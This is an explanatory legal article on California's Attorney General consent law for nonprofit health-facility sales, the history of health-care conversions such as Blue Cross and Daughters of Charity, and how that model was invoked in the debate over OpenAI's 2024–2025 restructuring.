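# Attorney General consent for nonprofit asset transfers and the OpenAI conversion

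## When does a California nonprofit need the Attorney General's consent, and was OpenAI covered?

In California, a nonprofit corporation that runs a hospital or a similar health facility must get the state Attorney General's written consent before selling a material amount of its assets or handing over control of them. The Attorney General is the state's chief law officer and also supervises its charities. This requirement, called the consent law here, is in sections 5914 to 5926 of the California Corporations Code.

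In 2024 and 2025, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was planning to take its business out of the control of its founding nonprofit. Critics asked California to protect the public as it had in health-care conversions. A conversion is any transaction that moves a charity's assets, or control of its business, to a for-profit entity. People debating the plan raised the consent law but often confused it with the 1990s conversion of the health insurer Blue Cross of California, and with the Attorney General's general power over charities, which exists whether or not the consent law applies.

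### Charitable trust

A charitable trust is the legal duty to use a charity's assets only for its stated purposes, whoever manages them. In a private trust, one person holds property for the benefit of another, who can sue if the first misuses it. A charitable trust benefits the public, or some large and indefinite part of it, so there is usually no single beneficiary to sue, and the Attorney General does so instead. According to California's *Attorney General's Guide for Charities*, the office represents the public beneficiaries and has both a right and a duty to protect their interests.

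A corporation can come under this duty without anyone signing a trust deed. The San Francisco Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), which a coalition of nonprofits, foundations and labour leaders sent to Attorney General Rob Bonta that April, relies on California Supreme Court cases for this point. In a 1953 case, the court held that a charity which accepts assets holds them in trust for its declared purposes, as though a donor had expressly limited their use. OpenAI's founding certificate similarly describes its property as "irrevocably dedicated" to its stated purposes. In OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), its lawyers argued that even if all the nonprofit's assets were in charitable trust, nobody had diverted them.

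A charitable trust does not stop a charity from selling its assets, but the proceeds must go to the same purposes. Price matters so much in these cases because if a charity sells a business for half its value, the public loses the other half.

### OpenAI's structure up to December 2024

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI, Inc. as a Delaware nonprofit in December 2015. In California it is a "foreign corporation", meaning one organised under another state's law, although it has its headquarters there and registered with the Attorney General as a charity in 2017. In March 2019 it set up a for-profit arm to raise money for computing power and staff. The arm's first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, anything above that cap belonged to the nonprofit, and the nonprofit's board stayed in control. On 27 December 2024 OpenAI announced that it would turn the arm into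 a for-profit public benefit corporation (PBC), a Delaware company with shareholders that must balance profit against a stated public benefit. (A California "nonprofit public benefit corporation" is a charity.) Under the plan, as quoted by the San Francisco Foundation, the PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would receive shares at a valuation set by independent financial advisers, and would hire its own staff for charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science.

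### The consent law, step by step

The legislature passed the first part of the consent law in 1996, for transfers from nonprofits to for-profit buyers, and added rules for transfers between nonprofits in 1999. The last large revision was AB 651, which took effect at the start of 2018. LegiScan's *Nonprofit health facilities* (2017) records that the bill amended eight sections and added one, and that the governor approved it on 14 October 2017. The core provision, *Corporations Code section 5914*, still had the 2018 wording in September 2026.

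Under the California Corporations Code's *Health Facilities* article, the duty to seek the Attorney General's consent falls on any nonprofit that operates or controls a health facility or one providing "similar health care", even if the facility has closed or its licence is suspended. In practice, these are facilities licensed for 24-hour care, such as hospitals and skilled nursing facilities. Section 5914(d) extends the duty to foreign nonprofits, but the facility itself must be in California under *Cal. Code Regs. tit. 11 § 999.5*.

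Under section 5914, a nonprofit needs the Attorney General's consent before it enters into either of two kinds of agreement. The first is an agreement to sell, lease, exchange or otherwise dispose of a material amount of its assets to a for-profit entity or a mutual benefit corporation (a nonprofit that serves its own members). The second is an agreement to transfer "control, responsibility, or governance" over a material amount of its assets or operations. The article gives no figure for "material".

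To make the second trigger harder to avoid, the section also treats some changes inside the nonprofit as transfers. These include bringing in a new corporate member that takes over governance, and replacing directors or making any arrangement, "written or oral", that shifts voting control of the board. A deal that gives a buyer the power to choose the directors therefore needs consent even if the buyer acquires no property.

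**Notice, public file and waiver.** The nonprofit sends the Attorney General a written notice with the information the office requires. The Attorney General must make the notice and the other papers in the public file available as soon as practicable. Transactions in the usual course of business are exempt, and the Attorney General can waive the requirement in writing, but only after a public meeting.

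Under section 5915, the Attorney General has 90 days from receiving the notice to consent, consent with conditions, or refuse. The Attorney General can extend this deadline once, by 45 days, if the office needs more time to get information from experts or state agencies, if the parties substantially change the deal after the first public meeting, or if the deal involves a health system with several facilities serving several communities.

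Section 5916 requires the Attorney General to hold at least one public meeting in the county where the facility is located before making any decision. The Attorney General must give at least 14 days' notice in a local newspaper and to the county's board of supervisors. The notice must be in English and the main languages that people at the facility speak. If the parties later make a substantive change, the Attorney General may hold another meeting.

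**The decision.** Section 5917 gives the Attorney General discretion to weigh any relevant factor, and lists ten:

- whether the terms are fair and reasonable to the nonprofit;
- whether any private person or entity will improperly benefit ("inurement");
- whether the price is fair market value, meaning the most likely price in a competitive and open market;
- whether the parties have manipulated the market value downwards;
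- whether the planned use of the proceeds fits the charitable trust;
- whether the deal involves a breach of trust;
- whether the nonprofit has supplied enough information to judge the deal;
- whether the deal may significantly affect access to health care in the community;
- whether the deal is in the public interest;
- whether the deal may significantly affect cultural interests that the facility provides for.

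Only the factors on access to care and cultural interests are specific to health facilities. The rest would make sense for the sale of a university or a research laboratory, which helps explain why people looked to this law when OpenAI announced its plan. The one firm limit on the Attorney General's discretion is section 5917.5, which forbids consent to any deal in which the seller restricts the medical services the facility may provide.

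**Experts and costs.** Section 5919 lets the Attorney General hire experts without competitive bidding and charge the nonprofit for them and for the office's own direct costs. For a general acute care hospital with 50 or more beds, the Attorney General has a health-care expert prepare an impact statement covering such things as emergency services and charity care. After the sale, the office can also hire experts to monitor compliance and bill whichever party, seller or buyer, has to comply.

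When the recipient is another nonprofit, sections 5920 to 5924 apply nearly the same procedure, with the same deadlines and factors. A transfer to an affiliate is exempt if the nonprofit gives 20 days' notice.

Section 5926, which AB 651 added, lets the Attorney General sue over a broken condition. The court can order the party to do what it promised, and the Attorney General can recover legal fees.

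### An invented hospital sale

Suppose Alder Valley Hospital, a California nonprofit with 120 acute care beds, wants to sell its buildings and business to a for-profit chain for $180 million. Alder Valley needs the Attorney General's consent because the buyer is for-profit and the assets are plainly material. If it files a complete notice on 1 March, the Attorney General has until 30 May to decide.

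The office hires a health-care expert and an appraiser at the hospital's expense, and announces a meeting in the county for 10 April. The residents who attend are worried about the emergency room. The appraiser then values the hospital at $200 million, and the chain raises its price and rewrites several terms. Because the parties have substantially changed the deal after the first meeting, the Attorney General can extend the deadline by 45 days, to 14 July, and hold a second meeting.

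In July the Attorney General consents with conditions. The chain must keep the emergency room open for ten years and maintain the current level of charity care, and the $200 million must go to a charity that pays for health care in the county. If the chain closes the emergency room in year four, the Attorney General can ask a court to enforce the condition.

Alder Valley would also have needed consent if it had kept its buildings but given the chain the right to appoint most of its board.

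### The notice rule and the conversion rule

Charities without a health facility face a lighter requirement when they sell their assets. Under Corporations Code section 5913, a corporation must notify the Attorney General in writing 20 days before it disposes of all or substantially all of its assets, unless the deal is in the usual course of its activities or the Attorney General has waived notice. The corporation does not have to wait for consent, but the Attorney General can use the 20 days to ask for an appraisal, raise objections or prepare a lawsuit.

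The California Code of Regulations' *Notices and Requests to the Attorney General* sets "substantially all" at 75% of the charity's assets, by either book value or market value. The Attorney General treats related transactions as one, so a charity cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a deal.

The wording of the notice rule makes it doubtful that it covers a Delaware nonprofit. The rule applies to "a corporation", which *Corporations Code section 5046* defines, for this part of the code, as a nonprofit public benefit corporation. In the guide for charities, the Attorney General says the notice requirements apply to such corporations "formed in California". The consent law, by contrast, has a separate subdivision that names foreign nonprofits. However, the Attorney General also warns in the guide that a foreign nonprofit may come under California corporate law if it has little contact with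 its home state and vital California interests are at stake, and the San Francisco Foundation argued in its petition that OpenAI should have reported its 2019 transfer under the notice rule. The text favours the narrower reading, but a charity in OpenAI's position could not safely assume that a court would agree.

Another rule does require consent, and it is not limited to health care. Under *§ 5813.5* of the California Corporations Code, a public benefit corporation with any assets must get the Attorney General's written approval before it amends its articles to become a business corporation. As a condition, the Attorney General requires certification that all the charitable assets will go to another charity, so the corporation cannot keep them when it converts.

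This conversion rule did not fit OpenAI for two reasons. First, it governs California charities that amend their California articles, and OpenAI's nonprofit has a Delaware certificate. Second, the December 2024 plan did not call for the nonprofit itself to become a business corporation. The nonprofit would remain a charity and hold shares, and only the for-profit arm beneath it would change form. A California charity with the same structure could also have made this second argument.

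### Why OpenAI was outside the consent law, and which powers remained

OpenAI did not operate or control a health facility, and that was enough to put it outside sections 5914 to 5926. Its Delaware incorporation made no difference on this point. A Delaware nonprofit with a hospital in Fresno needs consent to sell it, while a California charity that develops AI models can sell everything on 20 days' notice. Had the law covered AI developers, the December 2024 plan would have been a strong candidate for the second trigger, since it would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. OpenAI's lawyers called the statute "inapplicable" in a footnote to their letter of May 2025, and they were right. (By then OpenAI had changed the plan so that the nonprofit would keep control, and they also denied that any conversion was taking place.)

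The Attorney General still had his general powers over all charities under his supervision, and these plainly reach foreign corporations. *Government Code section 12582.1* defines "charitable corporation" to include foreign corporations that do business or hold property in California for charitable purposes. Under *Government Code section 12588*, the Attorney General may investigate a charity's transactions to find out whether it is carrying out its stated purposes, and may demand documents and sworn testimony. *Government Code section 12591* allows him to take the matter to court. *Government Code section 12598* gives him primary responsibility for protecting charitable assets, along with "broad powers" under statute and common law. He can recover the cost of a successful case from the defendants and suspend the registration of a charity that breaks the rules.

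The consent law bars a nonprofit from going ahead without the Attorney General's consent, which he can refuse because a deal is not in the public interest. But under his general powers, the charity may go ahead unless he persuades a judge to stop it, which requires a legal wrong such as a breach of charitable trust.

If a nonprofit is incorporated in Delaware, there would also be a dispute over which state's law defines a wrong. Courts normally apply the law of the state of incorporation to a corporation's internal affairs. The San Francisco Foundation's petition argued that California law should nonetheless govern OpenAI's charitable trust, because the nonprofit had built up its assets in California and always operated there. OpenAI's lawyers did not argue the question, citing their "productive cooperation" with both states' Attorneys General.

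Press reports often implied that OpenAI needed consent. In *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG* (2025), Goldman wrote in *Fortune* that OpenAI "requires approval" from Bonta and Delaware's Attorney General to carry out its plan. This overstated California law, because none of the three California rules clearly required OpenAI to obtain Bonta's approval. He could, however, investigate and sue. Goldman also reported that OpenAI had to finish restructuring by the end of 2025 to secure all of a $40 billion funding round. A lawsuit that only delayed the plan could have been very expensive, so OpenAI had good reason to want Bonta's agreement first. Bloomberg Law's *Block OpenAI For-Profit Conversion, California Petitioners Urge* (2025) more accurately reported that Bonta was investigating under his office's powers to oversee nonprofits and protect their assets.

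California and Delaware ended their reviews in October 2025 with documents that expressed non-objection rather than consent. In the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), Bonta agreed that he "shall not object" to the restructuring and cited the Government Code as the source of his authority. Delaware's Attorney General, Kathy Jennings, issued a "Statement of No Objection", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The *Daily Journal* headline, *Bonta approves OpenAI restructuring, saying he got concessions* (2025), described California's non-objection as an approval.

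## What had health-care conversions shown before OpenAI?

In a letter to Bonta about OpenAI, the consumer group Public Citizen (2024) called the conversion of Blue Cross of California "perhaps the key precedent". Blue Cross eventually paid its full value to charity, but the state Department of Corporations handled the conversion under the laws on nonprofit health plans, not the consent law. The main terms were in place before the legislature passed the consent law in 1996. The Attorney General's record under the consent law comes mostly from hospital sales and is more mixed.

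### Blue Cross of California

California's Attorney General supervised nonprofit health plans until the mid-1970s, when Attorney General Evelle Younger asked the legislature to give the job to the Department of Corporations. By 1983 the legislature had removed the office's remaining powers over these plans. In 1985 the Department approved the conversion of FHP, a nonprofit health plan, into a for-profit company. A competitor alleged that FHP's directors were acquiring it for well below its market value, and the Attorney General also went to court. In *Van de Kamp v. Gumbiner* (1990), the California Court of Appeal held that he no longer had authority over FHP, even under a settlement the plan had signed with his office in 1977.

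In August 1992, Blue Cross of California brought the Department a plan to move its most profitable businesses into a new for-profit subsidiary, WellPoint, and sell some of WellPoint's shares to the public, according to the company profile *WellPoint Health Networks Inc*. The nonprofit would keep the traditional insurance plans. Blue Cross made the transfer in 1993, and the Department at first approved it without requiring any payment to charity, according to Community Catalyst's *Conversion and Preservation of Charitable Assets* (2004). Blue Cross was still a nonprofit and owned most of WellPoint, but most of its business now belonged to a company with private shareholders. The Department later decided that the transaction had failed to protect the charitable assets.

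The dispute was then about the amount. Blue Cross offered $100 million. Governing's *Stinging the Blues* reports that Gary Mendoza, the Commissioner of Corporations, replied that this was far below the value the company had built up as a charity. In September 1994 Blue Cross proposed a foundation with more than $2 billion. Mendoza held a public meeting on the proposal that December. The Los Angeles Times' *Blue Cross Foundation Proposal Wins Support* (1994) reported that community groups largely backed the proposal. Some critics wanted safeguards to stop the foundation from passing money back to WellPoint.

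The Department eventually required Blue Cross to dedicate its whole 80% stake in WellPoint to charity. In February 1996 the two companies agreed on a financial restructuring to make this possible. The Los Angeles Times' *WellPoint Announces Recapitalization Plan* (1996) put the combined endowment of two planned charities at about $3 billion. The final amount, over $3.2 billion in cash and shares, went to the California Endowment and the California HealthCare Foundation, which make grants for health care. The Department hired independent consultants to value the company and advise on how the foundations should be run.

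The public received 32 times the first offer, although Mendoza's bargaining does not explain all of the increase. The charity's claim was largely a shareholding, so it probably gained value as WellPoint grew. Governing magazine also partly credited the company's political mistakes, including insulting a leading legislator and annoying Governor Pete Wilson. Still, if Mendoza had accepted $100 million, private shareholders would have kept the rest. Nevada's regulators never valued their local Blue Cross plan before Colorado's plan took it over, and Nevada received only $1.5 million for a children's health foundation.

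A health plan that converted today would still not need the Attorney General's consent under section 5914. Another agency, the Department of Managed Health Care, reviews health plans, as Chang, Gudiksen and colleagues (2020) explain in *Examining the Authority of California's Attorney General in Health Care Mergers*.

### How hospital sales led to the 1996 law

Hospitals were also converting in these years. Consumers Union's *White Knights or Trojan Horses* (1999) reports that hospital conversions tripled between 1993 and 1996, both nationally and in California, and describes the 1996 law, AB 3101, as the legislature's response. The bill's author, Phil Isenberg, had chaired the Assembly's Judiciary Committee during the Blue Cross negotiations.

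Attorney General Dan Lungren was already examining hospital sales under his general powers. A joint venture between the nonprofit Sharp HealthCare and the for-profit chain Columbia/HCA collapsed after his office announced its opposition, California Healthline reported. The legislature unanimously passed AB 3101, which took effect on 1 January 1997. California Healthline reported at the time that Wanda Jones, a hospital consultant, feared the law would have a "chilling effect" on deals because one official could now overrule a nonprofit's board, while Andy Demetriou, a lawyer, thought it mostly put into law what Lungren was already doing.

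Consumers Union, which campaigned to protect charitable assets, studied ten hospital conversions from 1993 to 1998. The sales created eight foundations and two charitable funds, with assets of more than $400 million. But none of the sales raised enough to pay for the charity care and other community benefits the hospital had provided. Five hospitals had usable figures on charity care (treatment for people who cannot pay) and bad debt (bills that patients could pay but do not).

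| Hospital | Converted under the 1996 law? | Charity care after conversion | Bad debt after conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good Samaritan, San Jose | No | down 88% | up 61% |
| United Western, Santa Ana | No | down 94% | up 58% |
| United Western, Anaheim | No | down 84% | down 38% |
| Pacific Hospital, Long Beach | No | up 71% | up over 1,000% |
| Riverside Community | Yes | down 31% | up 16% |

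Consumers Union suspected that some of the new owners were billing patients whom the nonprofit would have treated for free. Pacific Hospital was the exception on charity care, and its sale contract had strong guarantees on services and patient numbers. Five hospitals are too few to prove that guarantees work, and the table does not compare these five with hospitals that stayed nonprofit.

In their study, Mateo and Rossi listed four conversions that Lungren had reviewed under the new law. He approved all four, but his reviews varied a great deal. At Riverside in 1997, he refused requests for an independent study of the health effects, and the buyer promised only to keep the hospital's existing charity-care policies. For the sale of Queen of Angels in Los Angeles, he commissioned independent reports on price and health effects, extended the review and held a second meeting. The final deal included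 a permanent charity-care guarantee, and he stopped some of the hospital's directors from raising their own pay for arranging the sale. A few months later, he rushed his review of a Watsonville hospital's conversion and gave the public important documents only days before the hearing.

### What happened after consent

Later Attorneys General have often consented with conditions. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Surviving the AG Conversion Process* tells buyers to expect five to ten years of duties, such as keeping emergency services open, providing a minimum amount of charity care and sending the Attorney General yearly compliance reports. Attorneys General have also refused deals outright. JD Supra describes the refusal of a merger between the religious health systems Adventist and St. Joseph, after patient groups warned that rural areas would lose reproductive and end-of-life care.

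**Daughters of Charity.** In October 2014 this Catholic system agreed to transfer its six struggling California hospitals to Prime Healthcare, a for-profit chain, and a related foundation. Attorney General Kamala Harris consented on 20 February 2015. In the California Attorney General's *Proposed Change in Governance and Control of Daughters of Charity Health System* (2015), the conditions for one hospital, St. Francis Medical Center near Los Angeles, included duties to:

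- stay open as an acute care hospital for ten years, with trauma care and at least 46 emergency treatment stations;
- spend at least $18,056,084 a year on charity care for eleven fiscal years, rising with inflation, and pay any shortfall to another local health charity;
- provide reproductive services that the Catholic owners' rules had prohibited;
- consult a local board, including doctors and community representatives, before changing medical services.

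Harris also required Prime to make $150 million of capital investments within three years, which Prime had already promised in the contract.

Prime withdrew in March. Its lawyer counted more than 300 conditions across the deal, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Prime backs out of acquisition due to 'unprecedented' conditions*, and Prime Healthcare (2015) said the conditions would make it impossible to keep the hospitals running. Daughters of Charity, which had approached 133 potential buyers, strongly disagreed with Prime about the conditions, the Los Angeles Business Journal reported. Harris said Prime had not made its objections clear. Prime then published two earlier letters in which it objected to keeping five of the six hospitals open for a decade, according to California Healthline's *Prime Says Harris' Comments on Sale of Safety-Net Hospitals Falling Through*.

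In December 2015 Harris approved a deal between the hospitals and another backer, the hedge fund BlueMountain, again with ten-year conditions. The hospital system took the name Verity and filed for bankruptcy in August 2018. Santa Clara County offered $235 million for two of the hospitals but would not accept the 2015 conditions, and Harris's successor, Xavier Becerra, tried to stop the sale.

The county warned that the hospitals might close. KFF Health News' *California Attorney General And Santa Clara County Face Off* reported that bankruptcy judge Ernest Robles agreed that delay would probably reduce the care available to the public. He let the sale proceed without the conditions. The Source on Healthcare Price and Competition's *AB 2036 Seeks to Rectify a Loophole in California AG Merger Oversight* attributes the ruling mainly to the Attorney General's failure to object at the start,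 but the judge also held that the consent law did not cover sales to a public body. The county completed its purchase on 1 March 2019.

In August 2020 Robles also approved the sale of St. Francis to Prime over Becerra's objections, according to Repertoire Magazine's *Verity Gets Green Light to Sell 384-Bed Hospital to Prime Healthcare* (2020). The parties had disputed Becerra's conditions on charity care and community services. Prime had backed out of buying the same hospital five years earlier.

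**Madera Community Hospital**, a 106-bed hospital in the Central Valley, was the only emergency provider within a 30-minute drive for many of its patients. In December 2022 Bonta consented to its sale to Trinity Health, a Catholic nonprofit system. His conditions included price caps and five years of continued services, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *California hospital to close after Trinity sale called off*. Trinity withdrew within about a week. In *Affiliation between Madera Community Hospital and Trinity Health will not move forward* (2022), Trinity's Fresno hospital, Saint Agnes Medical Center, blamed "complex circumstances" and the added conditions. Madera closed in January 2023 and filed for bankruptcy in March.

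The conditions alone probably did not cause the closure. KFF Health News' *Giant Health System Almost Saved a Community Hospital* cited industry experts who said Bonta had granted most of Trinity's requests and who could not understand why it left. Madera was also already in deep financial trouble. Commercial insurers paid it only 59.5% of what their patients' care cost, against a state average of 156%, and it had been slow to apply for pandemic relief. KFF Health News' *After Uphill Battle, Company Is Poised for Takeover of Bankrupt California Hospital* later reported that another company, American Advanced Management, was poised to take over the hospital, but by then the county had been without a general hospital for more than a year.

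### Arguments for and against consent

Supporters of the law can point to a merger that did not require the Attorney General's consent. In 1999 Sutter Health's Alta Bates Medical Center planned to merge with Summit Medical Center in Oakland. Mateo and Rossi had listed the deal among those outside the consent law, which did not yet cover mergers between nonprofits. The Attorney General therefore had to sue under federal antitrust law, and lost. The court found that Summit was at risk of failing and that patients could go elsewhere if prices rose. According to Chang and colleagues, a Federal Trade Commission economist later found that Summit's price increase was among the largest of any comparable hospital in California. With a consent power, the Attorney General could have refused the merger or limited prices.

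Supporters also value the public meetings and independent appraisals, which reveal information that a buyer and a nonprofit's board may prefer to keep private. Queen of Angels is good evidence for this. Watsonville shows that a meeting achieves little if people receive the documents too late to read them.

Critics object to the delay. More than four months passed between the Daughters of Charity agreement and Harris's decision, while the system was losing about $10 million a month, according to AJMC's *Prime Healthcare Drops Bid for Charity Hospitals* (2015). Losses over that period came to roughly $40 million, more than twice the yearly charity care that Harris required at St. Francis. Davis Wright Tremaine advises nonprofits to reduce the delay by preparing their papers and paying for the health report early, but a hospital that is running out of money may be unable to do either.

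A more serious objection is that strict conditions can drive away the only buyer. Buyers who withdraw have a reason to blame the regulator, and both the seller in the Prime case and the experts on Madera doubted the buyers' accounts. But the critics get some support from the replacement deal for Daughters of Charity, which had similar ten-year duties and ended in bankruptcy within three years. The conditions may have contributed, though the hospitals had been losing money before anyone imposed them.

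The Attorney General also has wide discretion to weigh any relevant factor, so a buyer cannot know in advance what it will have to promise. Two months after the Madera deal failed, a bill drafted for the California Legislature (2023) proposed to bar some conditions that restrict the seller's ordinary business, including its freedom to negotiate rates. The legislature has not added such a limit to the consent law. Defenders can reply that past decisions are public and that many conditions, like Prime's $150 million, only hold buyers to their own promises.

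The power to refuse seems most useful when a charity is solvent and its business is valuable. Blue Cross could keep operating while Mendoza held out for a better offer, but Bonta had much less room to bargain because Madera could not stay open.

### Attempts to change the law's reach

The legislature has strengthened the law slowly. In 2014 it passed *Senate Bill No. 1094*, which would have given the Attorney General 90 days instead of 60 to decide on a sale, and an express power to enforce conditions. The governor vetoed it. Earlier versions of the bill would also have let the office amend conditions after a buyer broke them or misled it. Three years later, AB 651 added the 90-day period and the enforcement power, and extended the law to closed hospitals. Robles had identified that gap in another bankruptcy, when he ruled that a hospital that had shut no longer needed consent for a sale,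 as the American Bankruptcy Institute's *Sale of a Nonoperating Hospital Doesn't Require State Approval* explains.

Attempts to extend the Attorney General's consent requirement beyond nonprofits have failed. SB 977 of 2020 would have covered hospital systems, private equity groups and hedge funds when they bought or affiliated with health-care providers in deals worth more than $500,000, according to Hooper Lundy's *Proposed California Law Would Mandate AG Approval for Almost All Hospital Affiliations* (2020). It did not become law. A narrower bill, AB 3129, would have required consent for many health-care deals by private equity groups and hedge funds, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. In June 2025 the Attorney General's approval power still covered only nonprofit facilities, while other health-care deals needed 90 days' notice to the state, according to Healthcare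 Value Hub's *California Address Consolidation and Promote Competition* (2025).

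## Who applied the health-care model to OpenAI, and what did they ask for?

Public Citizen compared OpenAI with Blue Cross of California almost a year before OpenAI announced its December 2024 plan. A coalition led by the San Francisco Foundation and another nonprofit, LatinoProsperity, cited the same history in April 2025. Both groups mainly wanted charity to receive full value for whatever OpenAI's nonprofit gave up. A third group, Not for Private Gain, opposed the plan at any price because it wanted the nonprofit to keep control of the technology.

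### Public Citizen's letters

On 9 January 2024, Public Citizen (2024) wrote to Bonta that health-care conversions provided "a blueprint" for OpenAI. Two months earlier, OpenAI's nonprofit board had dismissed Altman as chief executive, then taken him back within days under pressure from investors and employees. Public Citizen suspected that the for-profit arm now controlled the nonprofit. It asked Bonta to investigate and, if the charity had stopped serving its purposes, to seek its dissolution. If he sought dissolution, or if OpenAI chose to convert, Public Citizen wanted investors in the for-profit arm to pay the full value of the charity's assets to foundations for AI ethics and safety.

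The nonprofit had reported assets of about $18.5 million. Its control of the for-profit arm and its right to profits above the investors' cap were worth far more, but Public Citizen acknowledged it was unclear how to value them.

In its letter of 30 September 2024, Public Citizen estimated that control of OpenAI was worth $30 billion to $45 billion, not counting the value of the nonprofit's own shares. OpenAI was then closing a funding round that reportedly valued the for-profit arm at $150 billion. Public Citizen based its estimate on the control premium, which is the extra price a buyer pays for the power to direct a company, beyond the value of its shares. It put the normal premium at 20% to 30% of a company's value.

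Public Citizen gave two reasons for a higher figure. The first was that most buyers who gain control of a business can only run it differently, but OpenAI's new controllers could take a business meant to benefit humanity and run it for profit. The second was that they would remove the cap on investors' profits. An investor who put $10 million into the first round, where the cap was 100 times the investment, could keep at most $1 billion. If that investor's share of the profits reached $1.5 billion, the nonprofit would receive the other $500 million. Without the cap, the investor would keep it all.

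The estimate could also be too high. The new investors had reportedly made their investment conditional on removing the cap, so the $150 billion may already have included some of the gain from restructuring. If it included a full 20% premium, the company was worth $125 billion without it, and control was worth $25 billion. Public Citizen's figure was a reasonable starting point for bargaining, but a regulator would have needed a proper appraisal.

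Public Citizen also made separate demands about artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which OpenAI means AI that works largely on its own and does most economically valuable work better than people. As conditions of any conversion, it proposed that:

- OpenAI pay for an independent expert board that reports to the Attorney General;
- the board define AGI, and OpenAI report to it regularly on its progress;
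- once the board decides that OpenAI has built AGI, OpenAI transfer the technology to the State of California, or at least license it free of charge to the state and federal governments.

Under the last proposal, the governments could pass the licence on to users who guaranteed safe use. Public Citizen called these ideas "unorthodox and complicated". The ideas went well beyond the Blue Cross settlement, which gave the foundations money and left the insurance business with WellPoint.

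### The April 2025 petition

More than 50 organisations joined the San Francisco Foundation's petition of 9 April 2025. One signatory was the head of the California Endowment, which the Blue Cross conversion had created. Two former Endowment executives had roles in a commission that OpenAI had set up to advise its nonprofit. Robert Ross, the former chief executive, sat on the commission, and Daniel Zingale, a former senior vice president, convened it.

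The petitioners began with the 2019 restructuring, when the nonprofit moved its staff, research and computing resources into the for-profit arm. They accepted that this was technically permissible, but only because the nonprofit's board controlled the arm. In their view, Altman's return in November 2023 showed that the board could no longer use that control, and the December 2024 plan would remove it altogether.

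They also said OpenAI should have reported the 2019 transfer under the notice rule. OpenAI's lawyers replied that it had reported the change to the Attorney General's office, but they cited an annual registration form from November 2020. That form was filed more than a year after the transfer, so it would not have satisfied a rule that requires advance notice. Their better defence was that the rule may not cover a Delaware nonprofit. The lawyers also said the nonprofit had received fair value in 2019 through a capped stake based on an independent valuation.

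The petitioners asked Bonta to investigate and then sue. They wanted a court to:

- stop the restructuring until OpenAI had dealt with all concerns about its charitable assets, control and purpose;
- require a full accounting, and a valuation of at least $97.4 billion that included the right to control OpenAI;
- transfer all the charitable assets to charities that were fully independent of OpenAI and able to advance its charitable purposes.

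Musk and other investors had offered the $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets in February 2025. By April investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion, so Public Citizen's 20% method would have given $60 billion. A real offer is usually better evidence of value than a formula, but this one is weak evidence of what an ordinary buyer would have paid, because Musk owned a competing AI company and was suing OpenAI. OpenAI's lawyers also called the bid a sham and cited a report that Musk would drop it if OpenAI gave up its for-profit plan.

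The petition also shows why the method of valuation mattered. It said Microsoft would take 75% of OpenAI's profits until it recovered its $13 billion investment, and then 49% up to a cap of about $92 billion. The nonprofit would receive only 2% during that second stage. An appraiser who looked only at the next few years of profit would have valued the nonprofit's interest at very little, because most of its value came from control and from profits that might arrive much later, if at all.

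In the San Francisco Foundation's press release *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets*, the coalition put the charitable assets at "up to $300 billion." It was counting the whole company as the charity's property, although investors had large claims on its profits.

Fred Blackwell, the San Francisco Foundation's chief executive, said in KQED's *Calls Grow for OpenAI to Make Good on Its Promises* that the petitioners wanted a proper accounting of the assets and an independent charity at the end. They did not object to conversions in principle.

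### An appeal to history more than to the statute

Neither Public Citizen nor the petitioners cited section 5914 or asked the legislature to extend the consent law to AI companies. They relied on charitable trust law, the Attorney General's general powers and what California had achieved in the 1990s. OpenAI's lawyers did cite section 5914, but only to say that it did not apply.

Both sides made mistakes about the history. The petitioners credited "actions by the Attorney General" with saving billions of dollars in the 1990s, but the Department of Corporations had handled Blue Cross, by far the largest case. OpenAI's lawyers replied that the 1990s actions had relied on laws such as section 5914, but the main terms of the Blue Cross conversion were set before that section existed.

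The lawyers were right on the broader point, though, because the Department had specific powers over health plans and California had no similar law for AI developers. The Blue Cross conversion was a good example of what a charity should receive when its business becomes for-profit, but it gave Bonta no power to order the same result.

Rose Chan Loui and Jill Horwitz, scholars of nonprofit law at UCLA, criticised the plan in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Conversion Sheds Nonprofit Purpose Without Justification* (2025). They relied on the ordinary rules for changing a charity's purpose and did not mention the consent law or the health-care conversions. The petition also drew on their earlier article with the scholar Ellen Aprill about the nonprofit board's control of OpenAI.

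### AB 501

On 24 March 2025, California Assemblymember Diane Papan amended AB 501 to stop certain nonprofits from converting, a stricter rule than requiring the Attorney General's consent. Bloomberg Law's *California Bill Would Block OpenAI From For-Profit Conversion* (2025) reported that the bill covered "startup venture capital nonprofits" with combined revenue of at least $100 million in any five-year period, without naming OpenAI.

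The bill would have barred these nonprofits from selling assets with a total market value above $100 million. It would also have barred them from becoming a business corporation, a public benefit corporation or "any other wholly or partially for-profit entity or form", as quoted in *Bill To Block OpenAI’s For-Profit Conversion Is Now An Aircraft Lien Bill* (2025). The second ban might not have applied to the December 2024 plan, since OpenAI's nonprofit would have remained a charity. The limit on sales was more likely to apply, if a court treated the nonprofit's exchange of its rights for shares as a sale.

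Under a consent rule, the Attorney General can approve a deal in return for a higher price or a promise about how the buyer will run the business. A ban is stricter because it leaves nothing to negotiate, however generous the offer. If California had banned health-plan conversions in the early 1990s, Blue Cross would have stayed a charity, but the two foundations would not have received $3.2 billion. A ban avoids arguments about valuation, and a company cannot wear down a regulator who has no power to approve a deal. However, it could trap a charity that is running out of money and needs to sell.

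The bill lasted ten days in this form. On 3 April Papan replaced its entire text with rules on aircraft liens, which are claims that a repairer or storage provider can hold over an aircraft until the owner pays. Bloomberg Law's *California Bill to Block OpenAI’s For-Profit Move Gutted* (2025) reported that the change came without an announcement. The official history in LegiScan's *CA AB501* lists it among the "author's amendments", so it came from Papan rather than from a committee. The legislature passed AB 501 as a bill on lawsuits and liens and sent it to the governor in August 2026.

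Papan's district director, David Burruto, told KQED the reason was that the policy was complex and the office needed more time and resources to examine it and gather views.

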